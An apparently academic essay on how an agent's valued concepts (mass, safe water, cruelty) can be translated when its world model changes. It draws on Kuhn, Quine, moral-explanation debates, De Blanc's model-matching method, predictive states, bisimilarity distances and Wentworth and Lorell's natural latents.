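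| Newtonian sentence | Read as relativistic mass | Read as rest mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loaded cart has more mass than an empty one moving beside it | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | True | False | Neither |
| Mass is the same for every observer | False | True | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same for every observer | False | False | False |

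The last row is false even though neither of its halves is false. This seems right, because Newton's mistake was to think that a single quantity had both properties.

Partial denotation gives the mass hoarder a clear answer whenever both candidates rank the same plan first, as when it chooses between a loaded cart and an empty one. When they disagree, its old value does not settle the choice. The hoarder could average the two and count the moving kilogram as 1.125 kilograms. De Blanc's translation map would allow this, since it can give each old state a probability. But if Field is right, the hoarder would be choosing a new value that partly resembles the old one. The probabilities would not express uncertainty about what the old word meant, because there is nothing for the hoarder to find out.

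Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing determines exactly which assumptions define a theoretical term, but thinks this is normally harmless because it's usually still clear what the term refers to. When it isn't, he recommends tightening the definition. On this view, the definition of "mass" could stay vague until people cared about fast-moving bodies.

In one of Papineau's harder cases, the choice of which old beliefs to keep decides whether a concept has any counterpart in the new model. Some models of the mind suggest that nothing in people's heads has the internal causal structure that common sense gives to beliefs. If having this structure is part of the definition of "belief", those models imply that there are no beliefs. If it isn't, people may just have been wrong about what beliefs are like. Papineau thinks the question has no determinate answer. An agent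 that values other people having true beliefs would then have to decide whether that value still gives it anything to pursue.

Later physics has made the translation of "mass" looser still. *From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026) argues that relativistic field theory takes energy and momentum, rather than mass, as basic. But a system's rest energy, divided by $c^2$, behaves enough like the old mass in several contexts to count as a generalised form of it. So a concept can have a reasonable counterpart in a model whose foundations don't include it, provided the translator doesn't require the counterpart to fill every part of the concept's old role.

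### Terms that people learn together

In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Thomas Kuhn explains why people might disagree about which beliefs to keep. Like Block, he thinks students learn Newton's terms, such as "force", "mass" and "weight", together and not from definitions. He adds that some of the statements from which they learn the terms are laws of nature.

Kuhn describes two routes to learning "mass", both of which begin with measuring forces on a spring balance. On one, the student learns the term from Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and measures a body's mass by how much a known force accelerates it. The student later discovers that bodies with masses measured this way obey the law of gravity. On the other route, the student learns "mass" from the law of gravity, as the property that determines how strongly bodies attract each other, and later discovers the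 second law by experiment.

Students who learned "mass" from the second law and students who learned it from the law of gravity agree on how much mass each thing has and on all the laws. Then astronomers find that the Moon's orbit doesn't fit the theory. According to Kuhn, the first group can consider changing the law of gravity but are "bound by language" to keep the second law, while the second group can consider changing the second law but must keep the law of gravity.

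The two groups expected the same observations, so "mass" had the same predictive content for both. But they would keep different beliefs about it, which could lead to different translations. This is awkward for a proposal that translates concepts by their predictions, because a list of predictions leaves out which beliefs the agent would give up first.

Quine would probably object to the word "bound", since he held that any statement can be revised. Kuhn doesn't insist on a sharp contrast either. He admits that real students learn from a mixture of examples, so they can adjust any single one while the others keep the vocabulary fixed. He thinks the vocabulary has to change if too many examples need adjusting.

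#### How many terms change at once

Kuhn is a holist about meaning because he thinks words, with occasional exceptions, have meanings only through their associations with other words. But the groups of words he thinks must be learned together are small. Before students can learn "force", "mass" and "weight", they must already be able to talk about bodies, places, times and accelerations, which they can learn to do without Newton's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* accordingly describes the failure of translation as one between "local subsets of inter-defined terms". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kuhn's early work the much stronger view that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are too different to compare at all. McDowell (2025), however, argues that Kuhn's thesis was local from the start.

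The local version is far more plausible. If two concepts of mass could not be compared, nobody could calculate that they differ by a factor of 1.25 at a certain speed. Still, a group of three words is too small for this example. Kuhn remarks in a note that the most important change between Newton and Einstein was in the vocabulary for space and time, which students had learned beforehand, and that the changes to mechanics followed from it.

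"Safe" may belong to a small group too. The old belief that safe water causes no illness depends on what counts as illness. After learning about germs, the agent might decide that people who carry an infection without feeling unwell are ill. If it translates "ill" this way, some water it would have called safe no longer counts as safe. So the agent needs to translate "safe" and "ill" together, though it can leave "strip" and "well" as they are.

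Even "water" can be hard to translate. Kuhn points out that for chemists in 1750, being liquid was essential to water. Chemists did not treat ice, water and steam as one substance until the 1780s. If an agent from 1750 wanted a village to have plenty of water and translated "water" as "H₂O", a well that had frozen solid could satisfy its goal. "Liquid H₂O" is a much better translation, but the agent can get it only by keeping the old belief that water must be liquid, which the new chemistry treats as less fundamental.

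Kuhn concludes that no exact translation is possible in such cases. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he recalls that he and Paul Feyerabend claimed that you can't define all the terms of an old theory in the vocabulary of its successor. A historian can instead learn the old language, as long as it is always clear which language is in use. An agent could likewise keep its old model alongside the new one. This would help it remember what it used to want, but to choose between a fast kilogram and a slow one, it has to judge a case that the old model describes wrongly.

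Kuhn compares scientific translation to translating literature. No translation preserves everything, so translators have to decide what matters most, and their standards of responsibility limit that choice without fully determining it. The same seems roughly true of valued concepts, except that the translation determines what the agent will do.

### Changing as little as possible

The obvious guide is Quine's maxim of minimum mutilation, which is to change as little as possible when revising beliefs. If the agent applied it to translation, it would choose whichever candidate makes as many of its old beliefs true as possible.

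The maxim is good at ruling out bad translations. It rules out translating "mass" as electric charge, because almost everything Newton believed about mass would then be false. It also rules out letting the agent at the well apply "safe" to whatever is in the well, because its old judgments about all the water it had called unsafe would then be false.

The maxim is much less helpful for choosing between relativistic mass and rest mass. On the two beliefs considered so far, the score is one each. You could try to break the tie by adding more Newtonian beliefs:

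| Newtonian belief | Relativistic mass | Rest mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | Kept | Lost |
| Mass is the same for every observer | Lost | Kept |
| The masses of bodies add up to the same total after a collision | Kept | Lost |
| Force is mass times acceleration | Kept for sideways forces only | Lost for moving bodies |

As an example of the third row, suppose two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram and each moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, collide head-on and stick together. If no energy escapes, they form a single body at rest with a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms. Each body had a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms before the collision, so the total relativistic mass is unchanged, but the total rest mass has risen from 2 kilograms to 2.5.

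The fourth row depends on the direction of the force. A force at right angles to the motion accelerates a body as though its mass were $M$. A force along the motion accelerates it as though its mass were larger still, 1.95 times the rest mass at this speed. Strassler, who thinks the idea of relativistic mass leads to mistakes, rightly objects that relativistic mass doesn't satisfy "force equals mass times acceleration" in general. But he says the law holds when the force lies along the motion, when it actually holds for a force at right angles to it.

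On this count, relativistic mass preserves more of Newton, but physicists have mostly chosen rest mass. Vargas (2022), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, describes this apparent replacement and thinks it raises a problem for Kuhn's holistic account of scientific change. Petkov translates a passage in which Einstein recommends using only rest mass because nobody can clearly define relativistic mass, $M$.

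Agreement at low speeds can't justify the physicists' choice. Lang argues in *Lecture 10* that the $m$ in the relativistic formula for momentum must be Newton's mass, because the formula becomes Newton's at low speeds. This shows which number to use for $m$, but $M$ approaches the same number at low speeds, so it passes the same test. Kuhn wouldn't accept the test for either candidate. In a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, he says that even at low speeds, where you can measure Newtonian and Einsteinian mass in the same way, "they must not be conceived to be the same".

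Counting beliefs is a poor method because the result depends on how you divide them. "Mass is the same for every observer" is one belief in the table, but you could replace it with a separate belief for each pair of observers, and rest mass would then preserve by far the most beliefs. Quine gave no rule for dividing beliefs or for weighing them.

An agent may be able to decide how much weight to give each old belief by asking why it wanted the thing. If the hoarder wanted mass as building material, it should give the most weight to the belief that mass measures how much material it has, and choose rest mass. If it wanted a hoard of moving bodies that would be hard to deflect, relativistic mass would be better. In both cases the agent uses a further value to settle the translation. If it wanted mass for its own sake, it may have no further value to appeal to.

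### Evaluative beliefs about cruelty

All the beliefs in the table are about how the world works. Beliefs about what is good, bad or acceptable may also affect how a concept applies. No water is free of all risk, so someone who calls water safe has already decided how much risk is acceptable. The effect of such beliefs is more obvious for a concept like cruelty.

Imagine an agent that objects to cruelty and holds three beliefs:

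- hurting an animal for fun is cruel;
- cruelty is always wrong;
- there is nothing wrong with fishing for fun.

In the agent's old model, fish feel nothing, so the three beliefs are compatible. In its new model, a hooked fish feels pain, so the agent has to give up one of the beliefs. It could conclude that fishing for fun is cruel and wrong. It could narrow the concept, so that cruelty involves something more than hurting an animal for fun. Or it could admit that some cruelty is acceptable.

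Only the first belief links cruelty to something you could describe without evaluating it. If evaluative beliefs don't belong in the supporting cluster, nothing weighs against this link, so the translation should keep it, which makes fishing for fun cruel. If they do belong, the agent's approval of fishing is a reason to narrow the concept to exclude it.

#### Do moral claims help to explain anything?

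In the 1970s, Gilbert Harman argued that moral claims aren't needed to explain what people observe. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021), a set of class notes, describes his two main examples. In the first, you see some hoodlums burning a cat and think "that's wrong!" The best explanation of your reaction is that you believe cruelty to animals is wrong, whether or not it really is. In the second, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. To explain what she sees, we do have to suppose that a particle passed through.

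If Harman is right, an agent can leave the wrongness of cruelty out of the cluster. It should keep the fact that people *believe* cruelty is wrong, because this helps to predict that they will shout at the hoodlums. That fact is about people, though, and might survive in the new model under some psychological description. The agent would then translate "cruel" like any other description of behaviour, and decide separately how much it minds cruelty.

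Nicholas Sturgeon, in his essay "Moral Explanations", denied that moral claims are idle in this way. Jobe (2010), in *Sturgeon's Defence of Moral Realism*, identifies two claims that Sturgeon accepts and Harman rejects. The first is that people can test and confirm a moral principle empirically. The second is that an event's moral quality can help explain why someone sees the event as having that quality.

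Sturgeon answers the question about testing by applying Duhem's point to ethics. A moral principle, like a scientific hypothesis, has observable consequences only in combination with other claims. For example, suppose we believe that fishing for fun is cruel and that Ann never does anything cruel. It follows that Ann won't fish for fun. If we then see her fishing for fun, we have to give up at least one of those two beliefs.

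This alone doesn't show much, because almost any statement yields a prediction if you may choose the other premises freely, which is why Ayer's criterion of meaning failed. A better test is to remove the moral claim and see whether the agent can still make the prediction. It can if it knows that Ann *thinks* fishing is cruel and that she never does what she thinks is cruel. Sturgeon could reply that Ann is good at recognising cruelty, so the cruelty of fishing explains why she thinks it cruel. The moral claim would then be part of a longer explanation. Whether it adds anything depends on whether the agent could explain Ann's opinion just by citing the pain of the fish.

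Sturgeon also gave examples in which a moral fact seems to explain behaviour. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) notes that it would be enough for him if moral facts explained any moral belief, or any observation, moral or not. In one example, a historian explains the failures of Woodworth, a naval officer who was supposed to help rescue snowbound settlers, by saying that he was "just no damned good". This accounts for a pattern in what Woodworth did. Calling somebody cruel can work in the same way, because it leads you to expect further cruelty from them.

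The notes from Pomona College (2022) add that Sturgeon considers the identity between Woodworth's personality traits and his being no damned good a discovery, like finding out what water is made of, and one that could turn out to be false. If this is right, the agent can look in the new model for whatever trait explains cruel behaviour. But the notes also point out that Sturgeon has trouble explaining how anyone makes such discoveries. Suppose the new psychology finds that some of the people the agent called cruel enjoy others' pain, while the rest don't notice it. The agent then has two candidates again, and it can't decide from psychology alone which of them to object to.

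#### Testing values along with everything else

Morton White, a colleague of Quine's at Harvard, wanted to extend holism to ethics. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, explains the proposal with White's own example. A woman believes that taking a human life is always wrong, that a living fetus in the womb is a human being, and that she took the life of her fetus. These beliefs imply that she did something wrong, but she does not feel that she did. White says she may respond by giving up the moral principle, one of the descriptive claims, or even a law of logic. He compares her to a scientist who expects litmus paper to look red but sees green.

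For White, then, a moral feeling can have the same role as the colour of a test strip has for the agent at the well. It can also change how a person applies a descriptive term, since the woman might decide that a fetus is not a human being. Likewise, the agent that feels no disapproval when it watches people fish could decide that fishing isn't cruel. It would have to translate "cruel" along with its principles about wrongdoing and the feelings that support them.

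White's view also seems to permit a worse revision, in which the agent avoids the conflict by denying that fish feel pain. It would be absurd to settle a question about fish nerves by consulting your feelings about fishing, and White does say that moral feelings are not absolute grounds for accepting or rejecting a claim. Minimum mutilation also counts against this revision, because the belief about pain is connected to much of what the agent knows about animals, all of which would have to change. The agent's approval of fishing probably has fewer connections.

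Quine rejected the comparison between ethics and science in *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978). We can test a scientific prediction against events that don't depend on our theory, but "we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves". He called this the "methodological infirmity" of ethics.

Quine gave a fuller reason in a reply to White, which Sinclair discusses. Ethics would need its own observation sentences, which all speakers of the language accept or reject when they see the same thing. "It's raining" comes close to being one. Quine considered "That's outrageous", and imagined acts so plainly evil that everyone would condemn them on sight, such as stealing a wreath. He thought the sentence still failed, because people also apply it to acts that look outrageous only to those with information that other witnesses often lack.

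White answered that being observational is a matter of degree, as Quine had admitted. Owen Flanagan thought Quine had chosen a bad example, because people agree less about what is outrageous than about what is cruel. Another critic, Campbell, replied that "That's cruel" also depends on information that speakers don't share. Sinclair points out that Quine later accepted that background theory affects every observation sentence to some extent, so this dependence can't disqualify moral sentences by itself. He suggests "That's bad" as a sentence children can largely learn from what they see and how their parents respond.

 

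Children probably do learn it that way, but their agreement may show only that their parents trained them alike.

"Cruel" depends on background beliefs about both the facts and what can justify causing pain, and the debate tends to conflate the two. Someone who sees a stranger push a needle into a crying baby may call it cruel until they learn that it is a vaccination. They lacked information, which Sinclair says is often easy to get in such cases. Two people who both know that a hooked fish feels pain may still disagree about whether fishing for fun is cruel, and learning more about fish may not help, because they disagree about how much pain a person's enjoyment can justify.

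Quine's position on moral judgments is unclear. *Quine on Ethics* (1998) reads him as denying that they are true or false at all, while Feleppa's *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics* reports that he appears committed both to this view and to its opposite. The agent faces the same difficulty on either reading. The agent can require any translation of "cruel" to cover clear cases, such as burning a cat for fun. To decide whether the translation should also cover fishing, it has to consult its other values. Two translations could fit everything it observes at the river but differ on whether it should object.

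## Translating by matching two whole models

An agent that translates one concept at a time has to decide which of its old beliefs about that concept to keep. De Blanc's method for resolving ontological crises avoids that decision. The agent looks for the map between its old and new models under which the two, taken as wholes, behave as similarly as possible, and then uses that map to find the counterpart of whatever it values. A whole model does predict observations, so the prediction thesis is not an obstacle to this method.

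### De Blanc's method

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning you could turn one into the other just by renaming states, the map should be that renaming. If they are nearly isomorphic, the map should nearly be a renaming. He expects the models to be nearly isomorphic in most cases, because both describe the same reality.

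He writes each model as a set of probability matrices. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, whose column for a state lists the probability of each next state. An output matrix $A$ has a column for each state, listing the probability of each observation in that state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. If the old model has $n_0$ states and there are $k$ possible observations, then $T_0^x$ is an $n_0 \times n_0$ matrix and $A_0$ is $k \times n_0$.

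The map $\phi$ from new states to old ones becomes an $n_0 \times n_1$ matrix. The method also needs a map in the other direction, $\psi$, which takes each old state to a distribution over new ones. (De Blanc writes $\phi^{-1}$ for it, although it need not be an exact inverse.)

To test a pair of maps, the agent uses each model to simulate the other. It starts from a state in the new model, translates it into the old model with $\phi$, applies an action there, and translates the result back with $\psi$. The combined matrix $\psi T_0^x \phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. The old model's predicted observations for translated states, $A_0 \phi$, should be close to $A_1$. The agent then runs the same tests in the other direction.

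De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero only if the distributions are the same. If one outcome is certain and the approximation gives it probability $q$, the divergence is $-\ln q$, which is about 0.69 for $q = 0.5$. It is infinite if the approximation gives no probability to something that can happen. For two matrices, you add up the divergences of their columns. The agent chooses $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimise

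$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each output term that makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version above follows his description in words.

### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

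He searched for the best maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and makes small changes as long as they improve the result. The search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change can improve even though better ones may exist elsewhere. An agent that stopped at a poor one could end up with a strange goal. The best map from ten runs was:

| New square | Old counterpart |
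|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Square 1 (left end) |
| 2 | Square 2 |
| 3 (middle) | Square 2 with probability 0.503, square 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | Square 3 |
| 5 (right end) | Square 4 (right end) |

The agent should therefore stand at the new right end, as de Blanc had thought most plausible beforehand. He had also thought it possible, though a stretch, that the agent should stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected. The output terms rule this out. If the new fourth square stood for the old right end, the old model would predict with certainty that the agent sees the right end there. The agent would actually see neither end, so the divergence would be infinite.

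The corridor is left-right symmetric, so the difference between 0.503 and 0.496 probably comes from where the search stopped. In effect, the new middle square is half of each old middle square.

We can use the same map to translate other goals the agent might have had:

| Goal in the old corridor | Values of the five new squares |
|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand on the second square | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
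| Stand anywhere except at an end | 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0 |

The second goal has the same problem as Newton's "mass". The old second square was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, and no new square has both properties. The new second square is one step from the left end, and the new middle square is two steps from the right end. De Blanc's map gives full value to the new second square and about half to the middle square. If the agent wanted the old square because it was two steps from the right end, these values are the wrong way round. The method can't correct the mistake because it ignores the agent's reasons for wanting something when it chooses the map.

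The other two goals translate almost perfectly because the agent can see whether it has reached them. Quine's later writings allow for this difference. In a passage that Verhaegh quotes, Quine says that his claim about the whole of science diverts attention from a more relevant matter, "the varying degrees of proximity to observation". The agent gets a distinct observation at each end of the corridor, but the squares between them all look alike, so it can locate them only by how they connect to the ends. These squares are like the statements that Quine placed in the interior of science, which experience affects only through "considerations of equilibrium affecting the field as a whole". De Blanc's sum could be a numerical version of that equilibrium.

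De Blanc also reports that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, and roughly true of the old model's middle squares, which return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. But the old model cannot represent being exactly in the middle, so the new model's middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

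### How one state's counterpart depends on the others

The agent can't choose the best counterpart for each state separately, because each test combines several counterparts. If the agent moves right from the new second square, it will certainly arrive at the new middle square. To predict this with the old model, it translates the new second square to the old second square, moves right to the old third square, and translates back. The best maps send the old third square to the new middle square with probability only 0.283, so this prediction has a divergence of about 1.26.

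The agent could improve the prediction by raising the probability of 0.283. But most of the remaining probability, 0.715, connects the old third square with the new fourth. The agent needs that connection to predict what happens when it moves right from the middle, so any change that improves one prediction makes another worse.

A state's counterpart can change even when the state's own columns stay the same. For example, a washing machine goes through four stages in a fixed cycle, and its light is on only in stage 1. The agent wants it to reach stage 3, the rinse. In the agent's new model, the cycle runs through stages called *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in that order. If the light is on in *a*, the rinse is *c*, but if the light is on in *b*, the rinse is *d* and *c* is stage 2. The columns for *c* are the same in both cases, because *c* has no light and leads to *d*.

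This dependence follows the connections within the model, so it supports holism less than it may seem to. Suppose the agent's models also include planets, which it observes separately and which have no connection with the washing machine. The divergences of independent parts add up, so if the agent uses separate maps for the two parts, the best map for the machine is the same with or without the planets. Quine also allowed for this. Verhaegh quotes him describing science as "loose in the joints in varying degrees", and as having distant areas that scientists can in practice revise independently.

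A more serious weakness is that the sum gives every column equal weight. A state the agent will never enter counts as much as one it occupies every day. If the new model contained ten identical copies of a state, errors about that state would count ten times. So the result depends on how a model divides the world into states, much as the count of Newton's surviving beliefs depended on how you divided his beliefs.

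De Blanc also notes that his method doesn't cover agents that get new sensors, models with continuous quantities, or two models that divide time into steps of different lengths. He suggests that an agent might consider a single large model with utilities for only some of its states, and then try to generalise those utilities to the rest.

### States defined by what they predict

One way to remove arbitrary divisions is to define states by their predictions alone. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, a paper on finding patterns in random processes, group together all past histories that give the same probabilities for the future. For a history $h$, the group is

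$$\epsilon(h) = \{\, h' : P(\text{future} \mid h') = P(\text{future} \mid h) \,\}.$$

They call these groups causal states. *Predictive states* is a better name here, because the definition requires only that they predict.

You can build the groups step by step. You start by grouping histories that give the same probabilities for the next observation. You then divide each group according to the probabilities for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. The washing machine has four predictive states, one for each stage. Once the agent has seen the light, it only needs to remember how many stages ago that was.

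Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that a predictive state is as useful for prediction as the entire history. Any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well must subdivide the predictive states, apart from histories with zero probability. Predictive states also require less memory than any other such grouping. Ten copies of the same state therefore become one, and two agents who agree about the probabilities will find the same predictive states even if their hidden variables have nothing in common.

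These results assume that the probabilities are known exactly and stay the same over time, and that the only information available is the process's own past. The process also has no actions, so to use the idea for an agent that acts, you would have to compare the predictions based on two histories under every plan the agent might follow.

#### From a concept to predictive states

A valued concept will rarely match exactly one predictive state. Suppose a supplier sends the agent either machine A or machine B, with equal probability. Both machines toss coins forever, but machine A produces heads 50% of the time and machine B 51%. A delivery note names the machine, and after that the agent sees only the tosses. If the note is always right, the two possible notes lead to different predictive states, because the probability of heads on every later toss depends on which machine was sent.

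If the note is right only 90% of the time, the agent can't be sure which machine it has. The concept "machine B" then corresponds to a probability distribution over predictive states. Before any tosses, the distribution gives 0.9 to the state where the note names B and 0.1 to the state where it names A. To transfer a preference for B, the agent could give these states the values 0.9 and 0.1, which are the probabilities that it has machine B in each case. It would then look for states in the new model with the same predictions.

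This distribution leaves out some of what the concept predicts. The agent expects heads with probability 0.509 in the state with a note for B, and 0.501 in the state with a note for A. Averaging these with the weights 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5082, but machine B's actual probability of heads is 0.51. The average is too low because predictive states summarise the agent's evidence, and that evidence doesn't settle which machine the agent has. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that any set of histories makes the same predictions as a weighted mixture of predictive states, but neither "machine B" nor "safe water" is a set of histories.

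Predictive states also cover everything the agent expects, including things it doesn't care about. If three forecasts about the planets can each be combined with either of two forecasts about the coin, there are six predictive states. To get states for the coin alone, the agent must first decide to ignore all other observations.

### When states merge or split

In the example of the accurate delivery note, suppose the agent's new model gives both machines a heads rate of exactly 0.50. If nothing else distinguishes the machines in future, their predictive states merge. The agent may remember which machine it received, but this doesn't change what it expects to see. A utility function over predictive states must then give both machines the same value, so a preference for B has no counterpart.

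People do have preferences between machines that will never differ in any observable way, although a verificationist might welcome the result above and ask what there is to prefer. If you like machine B because your grandmother built it, finding out that it's fair gives you no reason to stop. Similarly, hopes for a missing person can concern facts that will never affect what anyone sees.

De Blanc's method treats this case differently because its transition terms compare how the agent arrives at a state as well as what follows it. The new model still contains a state with a note for B that leads to machine B, so matching the notes also determines how the machines match. Swapping the machines would produce an infinite divergence, while the correct match has a total divergence of about 0.0004, so the preference is preserved.

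Without the note, the two possible matches would have the same divergence. The names "A" and "B" can't break the tie, because de Blanc requires the map to ignore them. The agent would still prefer one of the machines, but which one would depend on where its search happened to begin. In this case, it may be better for the agent to lose the preference.

A new model can also divide an old state. Suppose the agent learns that machines of type B have serial numbers, and that odd-numbered machines have a heads rate of 0.49 and even-numbered ones 0.53. If the two kinds are equally common, their average is the old 0.51. The natural response is to give both kinds the value that B had. But an agent that matches by prediction would give the odd-numbered machines A's value, because 0.49 is closer to A's 0.50 than to B's 0.51.

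An agent that doesn't know the serial number might miss the split if it looks only one toss ahead, since the probability of heads is 0.51 in both models. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.2601 in the old model and 0.2605 in the new one. Shalizi and Crutchfield warn that states that match on short futures may differ on longer ones.

### Softening the jump

It seems unreasonable that a preference disappears abruptly when a rate changes only from 0.51 to 0.50. One might hope to fix this by replacing "same predictions" with a measure of how similar the predictions are.

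Computer scientists have such a measure for labelled Markov chains, which move at random between states that each have a visible label. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. To measure the distance between two states, you run the chain from both at once and pair their moves at each step. The distance is the smallest probability, over all ways of pairing the moves, that the labels ever differ.

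*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) compares endless tosses of a fair coin with endless tosses of a biased one. Under this measure, the distance between the two coin machines jumps from 0 with no bias to 1, the maximum, with any bias at all. With rates of 0.50 and 0.51, you can make the machines agree on 99% of tosses, but they will eventually disagree. The two coins also behave differently in the long run. If you add a point for every tails and subtract one for every heads, the fair coin's score keeps swinging back and forth without limit, while the biased coin's score eventually goes off in one direction for good.

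If each machine stops after its first heads, the distance is $0.01/0.51$, or about 0.02, and it shrinks smoothly to zero as the bias disappears. So whether two nearly identical states count as close depends on how long their differences can accumulate.

An agent that will see only a limited number of tosses has less reason to treat the endless machines as completely different. Over 100 tosses, the probability of any event differs between the two machines by at most about 0.08, but over 10,000 tosses the difference can reach about 0.68. The agent can make the preference weaken gradually by choosing a time limit, but the two models don't determine which limit to choose.

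Fatmi and colleagues propose a stricter test for merging states, called robust bisimilarity. Two states pass if you can pair their moves so that they are certain to eventually reach the same state. The machines that stop after the first heads both pass the test, because they end in the same stopped state. Two endless machines with rates of exactly 0.50 fail, because they never reach a shared state. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that bisimilar states pass exactly when small errors in the probabilities can cause only small changes in their distance. It also extends the analysis to states that are merely similar and gives an efficient way to check both cases.

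They warn that merging bisimilar states may be dangerous if the probabilities are only estimates. The agent could follow this advice by keeping machines A and B separate until it is sure their rates are exactly equal. No finite number of tosses could make it sure, so it would probably keep its preference indefinitely.

#### Assigning histories by degrees

Another approach lets a history belong to several states at once. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, look for states that contain as much information as possible about the future while storing little about the past. A number $\lambda$ sets the price of storing information. The probability of assigning history $h$ to state $\rho$ is

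$$P(\rho \mid h) = \frac{P(\rho)}{Z} \exp\!\left(-\frac{D\big(P(\text{future} \mid h) \,\|\, P(\text{future} \mid \rho)\big)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A history is more likely to go to a state whose predictions are close to its own, and the measure of closeness is again Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each state's predictions are an average over the histories assigned to it, so the equations have to be solved by repeated adjustment. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, every history goes to just one state, and Still and colleagues prove that the result is the exact predictive states. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, a later paper, calls the approximate versions "lossy causal states".

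For the coin machines, suppose that A and B are equally likely, the agent knows from the note which one it has, and it wants to predict one toss. Set $\lambda$ to 0.00005, and give a value of 1 to the state that mostly contains B and 0 to the state that mostly contains A. As the agent lowers its estimate of B's heads rate, the preference changes roughly as follows:

| Heads rate of B | Probability of assigning B to its own state | Difference in value between B and A |
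|---|---|---|
| 0.510 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.509 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.508 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 0.507 or less | 0.50 | 0 |

The preference now fades instead of vanishing in one step, although it drops steeply at the end and disappears while the machines still differ. With $\lambda$ at 0.0001 or above, the method would merge machines with rates of 0.50 and 0.51 from the start. Looking further ahead helps to keep them separate by raising this limit, to about 0.01 for 100 tosses.

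Merging states often reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) applies this approach to a process that has infinitely many exact predictive states. A model with six states predicts almost as well as possible. With three states, the error measure is only 2% of its value with a single state, and with two states it is 9%. Three states may well be enough for forecasting, but they would not be enough for an agent that values one of the distinctions lost by merging.

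Still and colleagues acknowledge that their simple trade-off between prediction and memory is an ad hoc assumption. They adapt a general technique, the information bottleneck, which requires the user to specify in advance which information is relevant. They choose information about the future, which is sensible for forecasting. The agent could instead choose information about the thing it values, so that the method would preserve that information even if doing so took more memory. But to do this in the new model, the agent would already have to know what in that model corresponds to the thing it values.

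## Translating one concept without matching the rest

De Blanc's method needs a map between all the states of the old model and all those of the new one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some latents can be translated with much less. If an agent's latent meets two conditions, it can be worked out from any other model that makes the same predictions about a few chosen observables and explains how those observables are related. The two models can disagree about everything else. This seems to be the strongest formal reply so far to the claim that an agent can translate a concept only along with the theory around it, though it covers fewer concepts than you might hope.

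### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a world model, and they agree to divide some of what they observe into two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. An observable can be large, such as the results of a hundred test strips. The two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$ are:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, neither observable tells you anything more about the other, so $P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$.
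- Redundancy: you can read the latent off either observable alone, so there are functions with $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which very nearly meets them. The observables are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from the other.

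A made-up example meets the conditions exactly. Three fair coin tosses give the results $c$, $a$ and $b$. The first observable consists of $c$ and $a$, and the second consists of $c$ and $b$. $c$ is a natural latent because both observables include it and they have nothing else in common.

The pair $(c, a)$ also mediates, but it isn't redundant, since the second observable doesn't show $a$. Bob could explain the same two observables with the pair $(c, b)$, which contains no information about $a$. So Bob's latent will show whether Alice has what she wants if she wants $c$ to be heads, but it may not if she wants $a$ to be heads.

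### Why the translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent that mediates between some observables determines any latent that is redundant over them. The exact case with two observables has a short proof.

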